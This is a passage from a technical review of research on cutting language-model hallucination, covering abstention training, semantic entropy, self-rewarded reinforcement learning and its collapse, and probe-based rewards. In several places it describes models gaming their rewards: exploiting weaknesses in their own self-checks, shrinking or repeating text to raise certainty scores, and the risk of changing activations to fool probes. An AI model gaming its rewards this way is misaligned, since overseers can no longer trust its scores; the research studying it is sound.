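This fine-tuning raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions from 28.9% to 43.2%. When the model wrote biographies, correct facts per biography fell from 8.8 to 8.5 and wrong ones from 12.7 to 11.2. The model was overconfident about its own claims, so in another version Zhang, Peng and colleagues first trained it to judge answers better. Correct facts then rose to 12.1 per biography, but wrong ones also rose, to 14.4. With the older Llama 7B, the same version increased correct facts and reduced wrong ones. However, the extra training used reference answers to tens of thousands of questions, so the better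 results depend on truth labels from other tasks.

Piché, Milios and colleagues (2024) point out in *LLMs can learn self-restraint through iterative self-reflection* that an average score gives a response with one true claim the same mark as a response with a thousand true claims. They instead give a response one point for each true claim, subtract λ points for each false one, and give zero for declining to answer. A developer picks a target accuracy ρ and sets λ = ρ/(1 − ρ). At a target of 75%, a false claim loses three points, as in Kalai and colleagues' example of a stated penalty. During training, the model estimates which claims are true from how well its own samples agree, then puts the ones that are probably true into its next prompt to get better samples.

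The scores that Piché and colleagues report for DPO with a target of 50% imply the following changes in claims per response. On biographies, Llama 2 7B went from 6.2 true and 7.3 false claims to 5.4 true and 0.7 false. On summaries of historical events, it went from 5.2 true and 9.3 false to 8.5 true and 5.1 false. Mistral 7B made fewer true claims on both tasks and declined more than half of the prompts.

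The increase in true claims about history partly reflects vaguer writing. A claim with fewer details is more likely to be true, so training favours it. Before training, Mistral dated the Battle of Delaware Bay to 29 and 30 May 1652; afterwards it gave only the war and the two sides. After DPO, Llama 2 seldom declined to answer questions about invented historical events, but it declined every time when it was trained to imitate the best-scoring responses instead.

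*Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues, 2025) removed the need for GPT-3.5. The model writes 30 answers, and a small program groups their sentences by meaning. An answer gains a point for each sentence that shares a group with at least one other and loses a point for each that stands alone. DPO then trains the model to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest.

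On the LongFact benchmark, Llama 3 8B went from about 97 correct claims per answer to 118, while wrong claims rose slightly, from 24 to 26. Phi-3, a smaller model, fell from 70 correct claims to 60 and from 20 wrong claims to 11. It produced more sentences that stood alone, so short answers scored best in training. Chen and colleagues report that their method beats FactAlign, which trains on labels from a Wikipedia search, by an average of 1.95 percentage points, but this compares only the share of claims that are correct. On LongFact, FactAlign raised Phi-3's correct claims from 70 to about 92.

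### Training a model to say "I don't know"

For short questions, developers can directly train a model to abstain. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) had a model answer each training question once and compared its answer with the correct one. They then fine-tuned the model on the correct answers, each followed by "I am sure" if the model had been right or "I am unsure" if it had been wrong.

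R-Tuning-U, a variant of R-Tuning, chooses between the two endings without checking whether the model's answers are correct. The model answers each question ten times, and the half of the questions whose answers vary most get the ending "I am unsure". R-Tuning-U ranked correct answers above wrong ones better than R-Tuning did in eight of twelve comparisons. It did better in all six on ParaRel, a set of factual fill-in-the-blank questions, but in only two of six on MMLU. Zhang, Diao and colleagues call this way of identifying uncertain questions unsupervised, but the model still trains on the correct answer to every question.

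Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy*, removed the correct answers from the training targets as well. They also measured disagreement over meaning instead of wording. For each training question:

1. The model gives one answer at a temperature of 0.1, a setting that makes it nearly always choose its most probable words.
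2. It gives ten more at a temperature of 1.0, which lets the answers vary, and a second model groups them by meaning to compute their semantic entropy.
3. If the entropy is above a threshold, the training target is "I don't know the answer." Otherwise the target is the low-temperature answer from step 1.

The model is then fine-tuned to produce these targets. In the earlier example, where ten answers about PGGB split into groups of five, three and two, the entropy was 1.03. With a threshold of 1.0, the model learns to abstain on that question, and with a threshold of 1.25, it learns to repeat its own answer. If the model gives the same wrong answer all ten times, the entropy is zero and it learns to repeat that wrong answer.

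Tjandra and colleagues tested this on Llama 3 8B Instruct with four question sets: TriviaQA, BioASQ (biomedicine), Natural Questions (Google searches) and SQuAD. They left out the passages that some of these sets supply. Each set provided 2,000 questions for training and 500 for validation. They tried nine thresholds between 0.25 and 2.25 and used labelled validation questions to pick the best one.

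### The accuracy-engagement distance

Accuracy on the questions a model answers is a poor measure of how well it abstains. Tjandra and colleagues give the example of a model that answers all 2,500 questions in a set and gets 70% right. After fine-tuning, it answers only ten and gets seven right. Its accuracy is still 70%, but it is almost useless because it declines the other 2,490 questions.

Their alternative is the accuracy-engagement distance, or AED. If a model gets C of D questions right and I wrong, and abstains on the rest, then

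AED = √[(I² + (D − C)²) ÷ 2D²].

AED measures how far the model is from one that answers every question correctly. The first model scores 0.30 (C = 1,750, I = 750) and the second scores 0.71 (C = 7, I = 3). Lower is better, since a perfect model scores 0 and one that gets everything wrong scores 1. One sentence in the paper has this backwards, with AED highest when every answer is correct.

A model's AED can improve even when the model answers fewer questions correctly. If the first model learned to withhold 400 wrong answers and 200 correct ones, its AED would fall from 0.30 to 0.29.

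The table gives the average AED on validation questions from the same sets as the training questions. The "long" answers are single sentences, and the "short" ones are a few words.

| Training signal | Long answers | Short answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.380 | 0.467 |
| Correctness of one answer (R-Tuning) | 0.399 | 0.469 |
| Entropy over wording (R-Tuning-U) | 0.521 | 0.438 |
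| Semantic entropy | 0.364 | 0.428 |

Tjandra and colleagues report reductions in AED of up to 30.1% for long answers and 8.7% for short ones against the weaker of the two earlier methods, though they describe these as reductions in hallucination rates. The 30.1% comes from the comparison with R-Tuning-U, which treats two wordings of the same sentence as disagreement and left the model much worse than before training. Compared with the original model, semantic entropy reduced AED by 4% for long answers and 8% for short ones.

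The quality of the grouping also matters. The results in the table used Llama 3 70B to compare meanings. When a much smaller model did that step, AED on long answers was 0.411, worse than with no fine-tuning.

### Why uncertainty can match correctness labels

A model's own uncertainty could be a better basis for teaching abstention than the correct answers. R-Tuning uses the correct answers to check a single answer from the model, which can be right by luck. If a model spreads its probability over five possible birthdays, R-Tuning trains it to answer when its first choice happens to be right, but to abstain when it guesses in the same way about somebody else and is wrong. Semantic entropy is high for both questions, so they get the same label. Tjandra and colleagues similarly argue that semantic entropy measures the model's uncertainty more clearly, which makes the pattern easier to learn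 and apply to new questions.

Unlike entropy, correctness labels mark self-consistent errors for abstention, but the model may be unable to make much use of this advantage. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, even probes trained on truth labels had trouble telling such errors from correct answers. A model could memorise which training questions it got confidently wrong without learning to recognise similar errors elsewhere.

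The small scale of the training also favoured the simpler signal in this comparison. Tjandra and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters, and the models could not fit all 2,000 targets exactly. Labels might prove the better signal with more data, as they did in Shrivastava and colleagues' experiments.

Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, reached a similar result using the average log-probability of the words in a model's answer, which takes even less computation because it requires no resampling. They trained six Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to say "I'm not sure" on their least confident questions and to repeat their own answers on the rest. For comparison, they used labels to train each model to abstain where it had been wrong, and adjusted the label-free version to answer about as many questions.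 They detected no difference in error rates between the two versions of any model, although a test on 700 questions could miss a small one.

Only abstentions increased. Llama 3.1 8B originally got 44.5% of its answers wrong. After label-free training it answered 38% of the questions and got 16.4% of those answers wrong. If the original model answered everything, the changes per 100 questions were roughly as follows:

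| Llama 3.1 8B | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55 | 45 | 0 |
| After label-free training | 32 | 6 | 62 |

The model gave up about 24 correct answers to avoid 38 wrong ones. Asaria and colleagues report about seven abstentions that avoided a wrong answer for each one that gave up a correct answer, a ratio that must come from a looser threshold. They also report that 36% of all questions received a wrong answer with confidence too high for it to be flagged. This figure must also come from a looser threshold, because at the matched settings no model answered more than about 7% of questions wrongly.

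In a smaller test, training the models harder on their own low-confidence answers did not reduce hallucination. This is unsurprising, because many of those answers were wrong.

### What unfamiliar examples teach

Fine-tuning on correct answers can make hallucination worse. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) varied how many of the training examples contained facts new to the model. The model learned these examples much more slowly than those containing facts it already knew. As it learned them, its tendency to hallucinate rose in proportion to the number learned.

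Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. When a model has no basis for the answer in a training example, it can still reduce its loss by learning what answers to such questions usually look like. It then gives that kind of answer whenever a question is unfamiliar. Training on the correct expansions of obscure acronyms would therefore teach a model to respond to PGGB with something that looks like an expansion.

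In one experiment, Llama 2 7B was fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions chosen so that the answer was always B or C when the question was unfamiliar to the model, and A, B, C or D equally often when it was familiar. On new unfamiliar questions, the model divided its probability between B and C.

In another experiment, they made three versions of a set of trivia questions:

| Training answers | Behaviour on unfamiliar questions |
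|---|---|
| Correct answers throughout | Mostly wrong answers |
| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions, correct answers for the rest | Mostly "I don't know" |
| The same number of "I don't know" answers, placed at random | A mixture, much as on familiar questions |

The model learned to abstain usefully only when the "I don't know" examples were paired with questions unfamiliar to it. Kang and colleagues identified these questions by sampling 12 answers and counting the wrong ones, which requires truth labels. Semantic entropy and token probability can approximately identify unfamiliar questions without those labels.

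The same effect can spoil a reward model for reinforcement learning. Kang and colleagues trained two reward models on biographies labelled by an automatic check against retrieved text. The first used biographies by GPT-3.5, which contained many true facts unfamiliar to Llama 2 7B, so the reward model, which was built on Llama, learned to give high scores to unfamiliar claims. The second used Llama's own biographies, in which unfamiliar claims were mostly false. With this more cautious reward model, 64% of the claims in the final biographies were correct, compared with 53% with the first, and the number of correct claims was about the same.

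Fine-tuning can also make a model forget facts. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) addresses this problem with self-distillation, in which an earlier snapshot of the model acts as its teacher during training.

### Abstention on new kinds of questions

A model that learns to abstain on whatever looks unfamiliar may also abstain when only the type of question is new. In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, An and Xu (2025) trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on ParaRel and tested it on three other datasets. The table gives correct answers per 100 questions and counts unsure answers as abstentions.

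| Method | ParaRel | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SciQ (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 49 | 68 | 37 | 65 |
| R-Tuning | 41 | 26 | 11 | 15 |
| R-Tuning-U | 41 | 20 | 10 | 28 |
| Semantic entropy | 46 | 24 | 9 | 9 |
| FiSCoRe | 59 | 62 | 22 | 52 |

Models trained with the three earlier methods lost few correct answers on the training set but most of them on other datasets, whether or not the methods used correctness labels to decide when to abstain. By contrast, Tjandra and colleagues found that semantic entropy also improved AED on question sets that the model had not trained on. Their sets all contained ordinary questions, whereas training on ParaRel's fill-in-the-blank format may have made other datasets look unfamiliar to the model.

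FiSCoRe, An and Xu's own method, uses reinforcement learning to judge each answer separately instead of giving the whole question one entropy score. The model answers each question ten times and adds "sure" or "unsure" to each answer. It is rewarded for "sure" if at least five of the ten answers share that answer's meaning, and for "unsure" if fewer do. FiSCoRe preserved far more correct answers than the earlier methods, but it exceeded the original model's number of correct answers only on ParaRel.

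FiSCoRe also rewards answers that match the correct one, so the increase does not show that label-free training works. An and Xu added this second reward because a model could otherwise get the full confidence reward by giving the same wrong answer every time.

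## Reinforcement learning on rewards the model gives itself

FiSCoRe rewards a model partly for correct answers. Other methods use only an intrinsic reward, computed from the model's own outputs or probabilities, so they need no answer key. Most experiments with these methods use mathematics, where a program can extract the final answer and compare it with others.

### Certainty and agreement

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, sort intrinsic rewards into two families. Certainty rewards score a response by how confidently the model wrote it. One version averages the log-probabilities of the response's n tokens:

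reward = (1/n) × Σ ln p(token | question and earlier tokens).

A three-token answer whose tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 scores −0.34. The highest possible score is 0, which an answer gets when every token has a probability of 1.

Agreement rewards compare several responses to the same question. In majority voting, the model answers a question perhaps eight times, and each response gets

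reward = 1 if its final answer is the most frequent one, and 0 otherwise.

The most frequent answer serves as a pseudo-label. It counts as the "majority" even if it has fewer than half of the votes.

### The majority-vote update

He and colleagues analyse majority voting one question at a time. In their derivation, each round of training looks for the new probabilities that maximise

average reward − β × KL(new ‖ current).

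KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the new and current probabilities are the same and grows as they move apart. A larger β therefore means more cautious updates. At the maximum, the quantity reward − β ln(new ÷ current) must be equal for all responses, because otherwise moving a little probability from one response to another would improve the total. Solving for the new probability gives

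new probability = current probability × e^(reward/β) ÷ Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Responses with the majority answer have a reward of 1 and all others have 0. If the majority answer has a total probability of p, a full update changes it to

p e^(1/β) ÷ [p e^(1/β) + 1 − p].

Suppose that a model answers the PGGB question with "Perfect Guard Group Buy" 40% of the time and with the Production Guild 30% of the time. With β = 1, the probabilities change as follows:

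| Full updates | Perfect Guard Group Buy | Production Guild | All other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

If the two names swapped places, the model would be learning the right answer with the same numbers, because the formula does not depend on which answer is true. Researchers call this shift of probability towards the answers a model already prefers "sharpening".

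Taking more samples makes the majority vote more likely to pick the model's most likely answer, whether or not that answer is right. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works through the case of two possible answers, where the most likely answer is wrong if the model is right less than half the time. If each sample has a 40% chance of being right, a vote of nine samples is right only 27% of the time.

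A model's samples often include the right answer even when the majority answer is wrong. *TRUER* (2026) shows this by comparing how often 32 samples include a correct answer with how often their majority is correct. A better measure of consensus can recover some of these correct answers. The method in *CoRE* (2026) beat majority voting by up to 7.5 points when consensus was uncertain, and did about as well when the majority was reliable.

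### What the convergence theorem covers

He and colleagues prove that repeated updates drive the majority answer's probability to 1. Their theorem makes two assumptions:

1. The majority answer stays the same throughout training.
2. Every update raises its probability.

In the limit, the model gives only responses that end in the original majority answer, with the same relative probabilities as before. Under the theorem, the remaining probability, 1 − p, shrinks geometrically at a rate of e^(−1/β). With β = 1, each update would leave about 37% of it.

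That rate does not hold for real training, where each update goes only part of the way. If an update covers a fraction η of the distance to the optimum, the appendix's own equations imply that it multiplies 1 − p by

1 − η(e^(1/β) − 1)p ÷ [1 + (e^(1/β) − 1)p].

As p approaches 1, this factor approaches 1 − η(1 − e^(−1/β)), which equals the stated rate only when η is 1. If each update covers a tenth of the distance (η = 0.1) and β = 1, the factor is 0.94 at best, and halving the remaining probability takes about eleven updates. Even full updates (η = 1) start more slowly than the theorem states. In the PGGB example, the first three leave 59%, 47% and 41% of the probability that remained before each update. Two inequalities in the proof do not account for this slower start.

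The second assumption is also too weak as the main text states it. A probability could rise from 0.40 to 0.45, then to 0.475, and so on forever without passing 0.50. The appendix instead assumes that η never falls below some positive minimum. The theorem's main conclusion holds under that condition, because the factor above never exceeds its starting value. In a test on four mathematics problems, with 1,024 samples per step, the majority answers started with 7% to 15% of the probability and had at least 98.5% after 50 steps.

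### Early gains and later collapse

For their main experiment, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, and tested it on three sets of competition problems. At first, training on majority votes matched or beat training on the correct answers. Later, the reward kept rising while accuracy on the test problems fell.

They then varied the sampling temperature, the number of samples, the size of each update batch and the penalty for moving away from the original model. Nearly every setting eventually made the model worse. The model collapsed within 180 steps with 32 samples per question, and within 220 steps with 16. With the most stable settings combined, it still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, after about four passes through the data.

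The penalty, with a weight of 0.005, delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. This is unsurprising, because the formula above lets a model concentrate almost completely on one answer when β is that small. A strong penalty could limit this concentration. If β were 1 and the penalty were based on distance from the original model in every round, the 40% answer would rise to 64% and stay there as long as it remained the majority.

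He and colleagues found three ways of failing, depending on the reward:

- **Gradual decline.** Majority voting and self-certainty, which rewards next-token probabilities for being far from uniform, lost accuracy slowly.
- **Ever shorter answers.** One reward multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens. With every token at 0.9, ten tokens score 0.35 and a hundred score 0.00003, so the model learned to write very little.
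- **Repetition.** Rewards that average certainty over the tokens favour text in which each word is easy to predict, and repeating a phrase achieves that.

The convergence theorem does not explain the decline under majority voting. If every majority answer stayed the same, the share that were right would too, and single answers would become as accurate as the original vote. But in seven models trained under settings that speed up collapse, fewer than 1% of the rewards eventually matched the correct ones, so answers that had been right must have become wrong. The theorem treats each question alone, but in a real model all questions share the same parameters, so an update for one changes the answers to others.

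A developer without labels could easily miss the collapse, since the reward keeps rising. He and colleagues suggest using the number of steps before collapse to predict how much a model would gain from training on correct answers, and the two were correlated in the seven models. They call this measure label-free, but they define collapse by comparing the model's rewards with the correct rewards, which requires an answer key.

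### One problem at a time

To separate sharpening from these interactions, He and colleagues trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, with the average log-probability as the reward. In 22 runs the model only became more certain of the answer it had started with, right or wrong. In the other three, two wrong answers became right and one right answer became wrong.

Training on a single problem could still help with others. The model was trained separately on each of six problems for which the reward mostly favoured wrong answers, then tested on two other problems. Its answers to both went from wrong to right. These were the same two problems that had improved when the model trained on them directly, so they were a favourable choice, already known to benefit from sharpening.

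The model also remained stable for 600 steps when trained on 32 or 128 problems, but collapsed when trained on 512 or more. He et al. suggest that training on a small set changes the model's answers to those problems and leaves its general behaviour mostly intact. This makes intrinsic rewards better suited to test-time training, in which a model trains on the questions it has to answer, without being given the answers. Training on the 40 problems of one competition improved results on those problems and on another competition.

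They also trained the model on 32 problems for which almost every majority answer was wrong. Its accuracy on other problems still improved, but it became more and more certain of wrong answers to those 32. That may be acceptable if the problems are only practice material, but it is a serious fault if they are questions from users.

### Why wrong votes can still help

A model trained with its own majority vote as the reward can become more accurate than the original model's vote. He et al. trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 30 competition problems without the answers. The trained model's single answers were right 68.1% of the time, while the original model's majority answer over 1,024 samples was right 50.8% of the time. Training could not have produced this gain just by making the model favor its original majority answer on each problem, so training on some problems must have improved the answers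 to others.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, offer an explanation. A training step adds up the changes computed from a whole batch of problems and applies the sum to the shared parameters. In their measurements, a problem's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it. The effect of many wrong votes therefore depends on whether their errors push in the same direction. The sum of 100 errors of equal size is only about ten times as large as one error if they point in unrelated directions, but 100 times as large if they all point the same way.

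Wilson and colleagues compared the updates from majority votes with those from correct answers in five models. After correction for noise, the two pointed in the same direction, with a cosine similarity of about 1. The researchers also corrupted the correct labels and found that the number of wrong labels mattered less than whether they followed a pattern. Flipping about 20% of the labels at random left the direction unchanged, but flipping the same share according to response length lowered the similarity to 0.29.

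They then trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps and tested it on 134 difficult problems held out from training. The original majority answer was wrong on 66 of these. After training, the majority answer was correct on 13 of those 66 and had become wrong on only about three of the other 68.

Rewards based on correct labels still gave better results than rewards based on majority votes. On a broader test of 500 problems, the accuracy of single answers rose by about 24 points with majority-vote rewards and 26 with correct labels. The gap was larger when the model's answer was chosen by a vote over 64 samples, where accuracy rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority-vote rewards and to 84.5% with correct labels. Majority-vote rewards mostly brought single answers closer to what the vote already gave, while correct labels also changed the outcome of many votes.

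These training runs were short and used one model from the Qwen family. Wilson and colleagues note that Qwen models can improve even when trained on rewards unrelated to correctness. They expect majority voting to fail when errors are shared across questions, as with widespread misconceptions, but they did not test this.

### Rewards from self-verification

A model can also check its own answers and use the verdict as a reward. He et al. tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. To make 59 from 4, 7 and 9, a player has to find 7 × 9 − 4, but anyone can check that expression in seconds. He et al. class this as an external reward because the verdict depends on arithmetic rather than the model's confidence, although here the model does the arithmetic itself.

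Two base models became more accurate when trained this way than when trained with a certainty reward. After about 200 steps, the rewards became less accurate as the model learned to exploit weaknesses in its own checking. The rewards then recovered, with more than half correct, and the share of solved puzzles kept rising. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-1.7B improved from just over 60% accuracy to over 80%. The base version improved with only one of two checking prompts, so the method depends on how well a model can follow the checking instructions.

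### From mathematics to facts

Some of these advantages probably do not carry over to recalled facts. Learning to work carefully on one mathematics problem helps a model with the next, but careful work will not help it figure out what PGGB stands for. Checking an answer is no easier, because a model that has never learned the name "Production Guild of Great Britain" has little to check it against. A proposed Countdown solution, by contrast, contains everything needed to check it. Self-verification should therefore help less with obscure facts, though this is an inference, since He and colleagues tested it only on Countdown.

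Wilson and colleagues' comparison of updates also excluded problems on which a model's samples were all right or all wrong, because correct labels give no direction for an update on those problems. If a model never produces the right expansion of PGGB, correct labels reward none of its attempts, but a majority vote still rewards a false one.

Sharpening could also make hallucinations harder to detect. In the PGGB example, the chance that ten samples are all "Perfect Guard Group Buy" is almost zero before training and nearly one in two after three full updates. A detector that looks for disagreement between samples would then miss the error more often. This follows from the formula, but none of these studies tested detectors on a model before and after such training.

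An intrinsic reward may also discourage abstention. A vote counts "I don't know" as just another answer, so a more common false answer can displace it. For example, if a model abstains on 35% of its attempts and gives the same false name on 40%, three full updates with β = 1 reduce abstention to 4%. Training could also lead a model to abstain on everything, since always answering "I don't know" is perfectly consistent. Neither outcome has been tested directly with a purely intrinsic reward. *TruthRL* (2025), which used truth labels, found that penalising abstention led to more hallucinations and that rewarding it led to too much abstention.

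### Tests on long factual answers

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains models to write long answers that include more of what they already know and fewer false claims. The method, KLCF, has two stages. Before reinforcement learning, the base model answers each prompt eight times and another model extracts the claims. A verifier checks each claim against Wikipedia and marks it as supported, refuted or undecided. The supported claims, without duplicates and minor details, become a checklist for the prompt. A small model learns from the supported and refuted claims to score how likely a claim is to be true.

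During reinforcement learning, three rewards measure factuality:

- **Recall:** the share of the checklist that the answer states correctly.
- **Precision:** of the checklist items that the answer either states correctly or contradicts, the share it states correctly.
- **Truthfulness:** the average score of all the answer's claims.

Suppose an answer gets 12 of 20 checklist items right, contradicts three and omits five, and its claims have an average truthfulness score of 0.7. Its recall is 0.6 and its precision is 0.8. Li and colleagues' best version weights recall and precision by ¼ each and truthfulness by ½, for a total of 0.70. Further rewards cover general quality, format and length.

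KLCF needs no searches during reinforcement learning, but it is weakly supervised because it uses Wikipedia to determine which of the base model's claims count as true. Li and colleagues, however, describe its signals as coming entirely from the model's internal knowledge.

The table gives results for Qwen2.5-14B. FActScore is the share of an answer's claims that retrieved text supports. LongWiki is a separate benchmark. Its recall measures how many supported facts an answer contains, up to 32.

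| Factuality rewards | FActScore | LongWiki precision | LongWiki recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 46.8% | 43.5% | 66.1% |
| Checklist only | 48.8% | 42.4% | 67.8% |
| Truthfulness only | 69.6% | 72.4% | 36.9% |
| Both | 61.2% | 55.2% | 68.1% |

The truthfulness reward alone gave the most accurate claims but cut recall almost in half, since an answer with a few safe claims scores well. Adding the checklist restored the lost facts but made the claims somewhat less accurate.

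The same experiments include Intuitor, which uses self-certainty as its only reward and so directly tests an intrinsic reward on factual writing. Li and colleagues applied Intuitor to a different starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, and also trained that model with KLCF for comparison.

| Measure | Before training | Intuitor | KLCF |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 48.7% | 52.7% | 55.7% |
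| LongWiki precision | 53.2% | 58.0% | 59.7% |
| LongWiki recall | 50.3% | 50.5% | 66.3% |
| LongFact precision | 76.0% | 77.4% | 78.3% |
| LongFact recall | 40.3% | 39.7% | 66.8% |

Rewarding certainty alone made claims somewhat more accurate without much effect on recall. KLCF was only slightly more precise, and its advantage was mostly in recall. Its checklist rewards recall directly, so the comparison does not isolate the value of the Wikipedia labels. The final scores also do not show whether longer training with Intuitor would lead to the decline that He and colleagues found in mathematics.

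### Tests on short factual questions

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, tested majority voting on factual recall with a reward that also gives credit for abstaining. Before training, they had the model answer each of 750 training questions 32 times. If at least 20 answers agreed, that answer became the key. Otherwise the question had no key. During training, an answer that matched the key earned one point, any other answer earned nothing, and "I don't know" earned half a point. Answering therefore had a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model was more likely than not to match the key.

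The table compares this with training on the real answer key. It gives scores on new questions, where 100 means every answer is right and 50 is the score for always abstaining.

| Model and questions | Before training | Own vote | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, PopQA | 65.3 | 71.2 | 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 63.3 | 65.9 | 69.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions | 50.7 | 57.7 | 55.1 |
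| Llama-3.1-8B, PopQA | 80.7 | 82.9 | 83.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 78.8 | 80.5 | 81.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions | 61.1 | 60.9 | 59.8 |

On average, rewarding the model with its own vote scored only 0.2 points below rewarding it with the answer key. The gap is small partly because more than a third of right answers on Natural Questions were marked wrong for being worded differently from the reference. On the other two question sets, the vote was 1.2 points behind. Rewards from a judge model that could see the reference answers worked better than either, scoring 3.1 points above the vote.

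The gain came from abstention. For every 100 new questions, training on the vote turned about 0.8 wrong answers into right ones and 1.1 right answers into wrong ones. Training on the real answer key did little better, correcting 1.5 answers and spoiling 1.3. The result was very different in mathematics, where majority voting added 24 points to single-answer accuracy in Wilson and colleagues' experiment. For factual questions, training mainly taught the models to do in one attempt what they could already do by answering 32 times and abstaining when the answers disagreed, which saves a lot of computation but does not add knowledge.

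None of the 18 runs with this reward collapsed. The votes came from the original model and never changed, so errors that arose during training could not affect the labels. A penalty for moving away from the original model and the short training runs of 120 steps probably also helped. In mathematics, Wilson and colleagues found that votes from the original model worked much less well than new votes taken during training. The results probably differ because the original votes already contain what a model needs to learn about when to abstain, whereas in mathematics the votes can improve along with the model.

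The vote worked worst for Qwen on TriviaQA, where the model was overconfident. Its answers reached 50% accuracy only when 29 of the 32 samples agreed. With the threshold at 20, training rewarded many answers that were probably wrong, and the model abstained on only 12% of new questions. Raising the threshold to 27 brought the score back to the level reached with the answer key, but a developer needs a sample of labelled questions to tell that a model needs the higher threshold.

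## Training on cheap automatic labels

A large model with web search can label answers without human work, but it is too slow and expensive to check the millions of answers that a model writes during reinforcement learning. A common weakly supervised solution is to run the large model once on a fixed sample, train a cheaper model to predict its labels, and use the cheaper model to score everything else. Li and colleagues used this method for their truthfulness reward.

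### Rewards read from activations

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes as the imitators. They trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open 12-billion-parameter model from Google, on rewards that the probes computed from the model's own activations.

The questions came from Longfact++, which has about 20,000 training prompts asking for long answers on biography, science, medicine, law and other subjects. Gemma wrote four answers to each, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model, split them into claims. Gemini then checked each claim twice with web search. If the two verdicts differed, the claim counted as undecided. Of nearly 5 million claims, 65% were supported, 23% unsupported and 12% undecided. The average answer contained 65 claims, 15 of them unsupported.

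Next, Gemma had to respond to each unsupported claim by maintaining, retracting or correcting it. The original model maintained 39% of them. It tried to correct 48%, but only 15% of those corrections fixed the error. Gemini graded the corrections and retractions, again with web search, and Prasad and colleagues trained four probes on all of these labels:

| Probe | What it predicts | Use |
|---|---|---|
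| Localisation | Whether neighbouring tokens belong to the same claim | Finding claims |
| Classification | Whether Gemini would mark the claim unsupported | Flagging claims |
| Correction | Whether a correction fixes the error without adding a new one | Reward |
| Retraction | Whether a retraction withdraws the part that is wrong | Reward |

The classification probe had an AUROC of 0.94 on claims held out from training. Reinforcement learning then repeated these steps:

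1. The model in training answers a Longfact++ question.
2. A frozen copy of the original Gemma reads the answer. The localisation and classification probes use its activations to flag claims that are at least 70% likely to be unsupported.
3. The model writes 32 responses to each flagged claim.
4. The frozen copy reads each response, and the correction or retraction probe turns its activations into a reward.
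5. Training makes the responses with higher rewards more likely.

Because the probes read the activations of the frozen copy, the model in training can raise its reward only by changing its text. If the probes read its own activations, the model could earn a higher reward by changing those while writing the same false text. The original Gemma also acts as a judge and rejects responses that are unreadable or too vague.

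Retracting a claim is easier than correcting it, so a retraction earns less. A correction earns roughly its probe score, and a retraction earns

0.65 × (probe score − λ),

where λ rises whenever retractions make up more than 40% of the responses. With λ at 0.1, an excellent retraction that scores 0.9 earns 0.52, less than a doubtful correction that scores 0.6.

The rules give no positive reward for maintaining a claim, even though the probes sometimes flag true ones. Before training, Gemma maintained about 37% of the true claims that the probes flagged. After training, it withdrew or altered almost all of them.

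### Where the 58% reduction comes from

After training, the probes monitor the model as it writes. When they flag a claim, the model writes 32 possible responses. A majority vote decides between correcting and retracting, and the reward probe picks the best response of the chosen kind. The system inserts this response, which usually opens with a phrase such as "actually, let me check that", after the claim, and the model continues from there.

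Prasad and colleagues report that this reduces hallucinations by 58%. Their results on 999 test questions imply the following averages:

| Stage | False claims per answer | Share of the original removed |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | – |
| Trained model, nothing inserted | 15.8 | 10 points |
| Trained model, responses inserted | 9.6 | 35 points |
| After adjusting for resolved claims | 7.4 | 13 points |

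The last row subtracts 3.1 false claims that the model successfully corrected or retracted and adds 0.9 true claims that it wrongly changed.

The largest part, 35 points, comes from the text after each insertion, where the model makes fewer false claims. Prasad and colleagues suggest that the insertions make it more cautious. It does make slightly fewer claims, 59 per answer instead of 64, but this drop is too small to explain the whole effect. Much of the effect also does not depend on reinforcement learning. The untrained Gemma, with the same probes and its own responses inserted, had 31% fewer hallucinations. Ordinary fine-tuning on the graded responses increased the reduction to 39% in a single run.

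The model corrected only 1.2 of the 9.6 false claims in an average final answer. It retracted 1.9 and mishandled 2.3, and the probes missed the other 4.2. Some of the corrections supplied little new information. In one example, the model had invented a crash on a particular highway as a cause of severe blood loss. It replaced this with a general statement about internal bleeding and dehydration, and Gemini graded the claim as fixed.

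Retractions can also introduce errors. In one answer, the model wrote that *Eisner v. Macomber* did not seem to exist in tax law, although it is a well-known US Supreme Court case. In about 3% of answers, a mistaken retraction like this disrupted the rest of the text, and the model repeatedly discussed a subject and then denied any knowledge of it.

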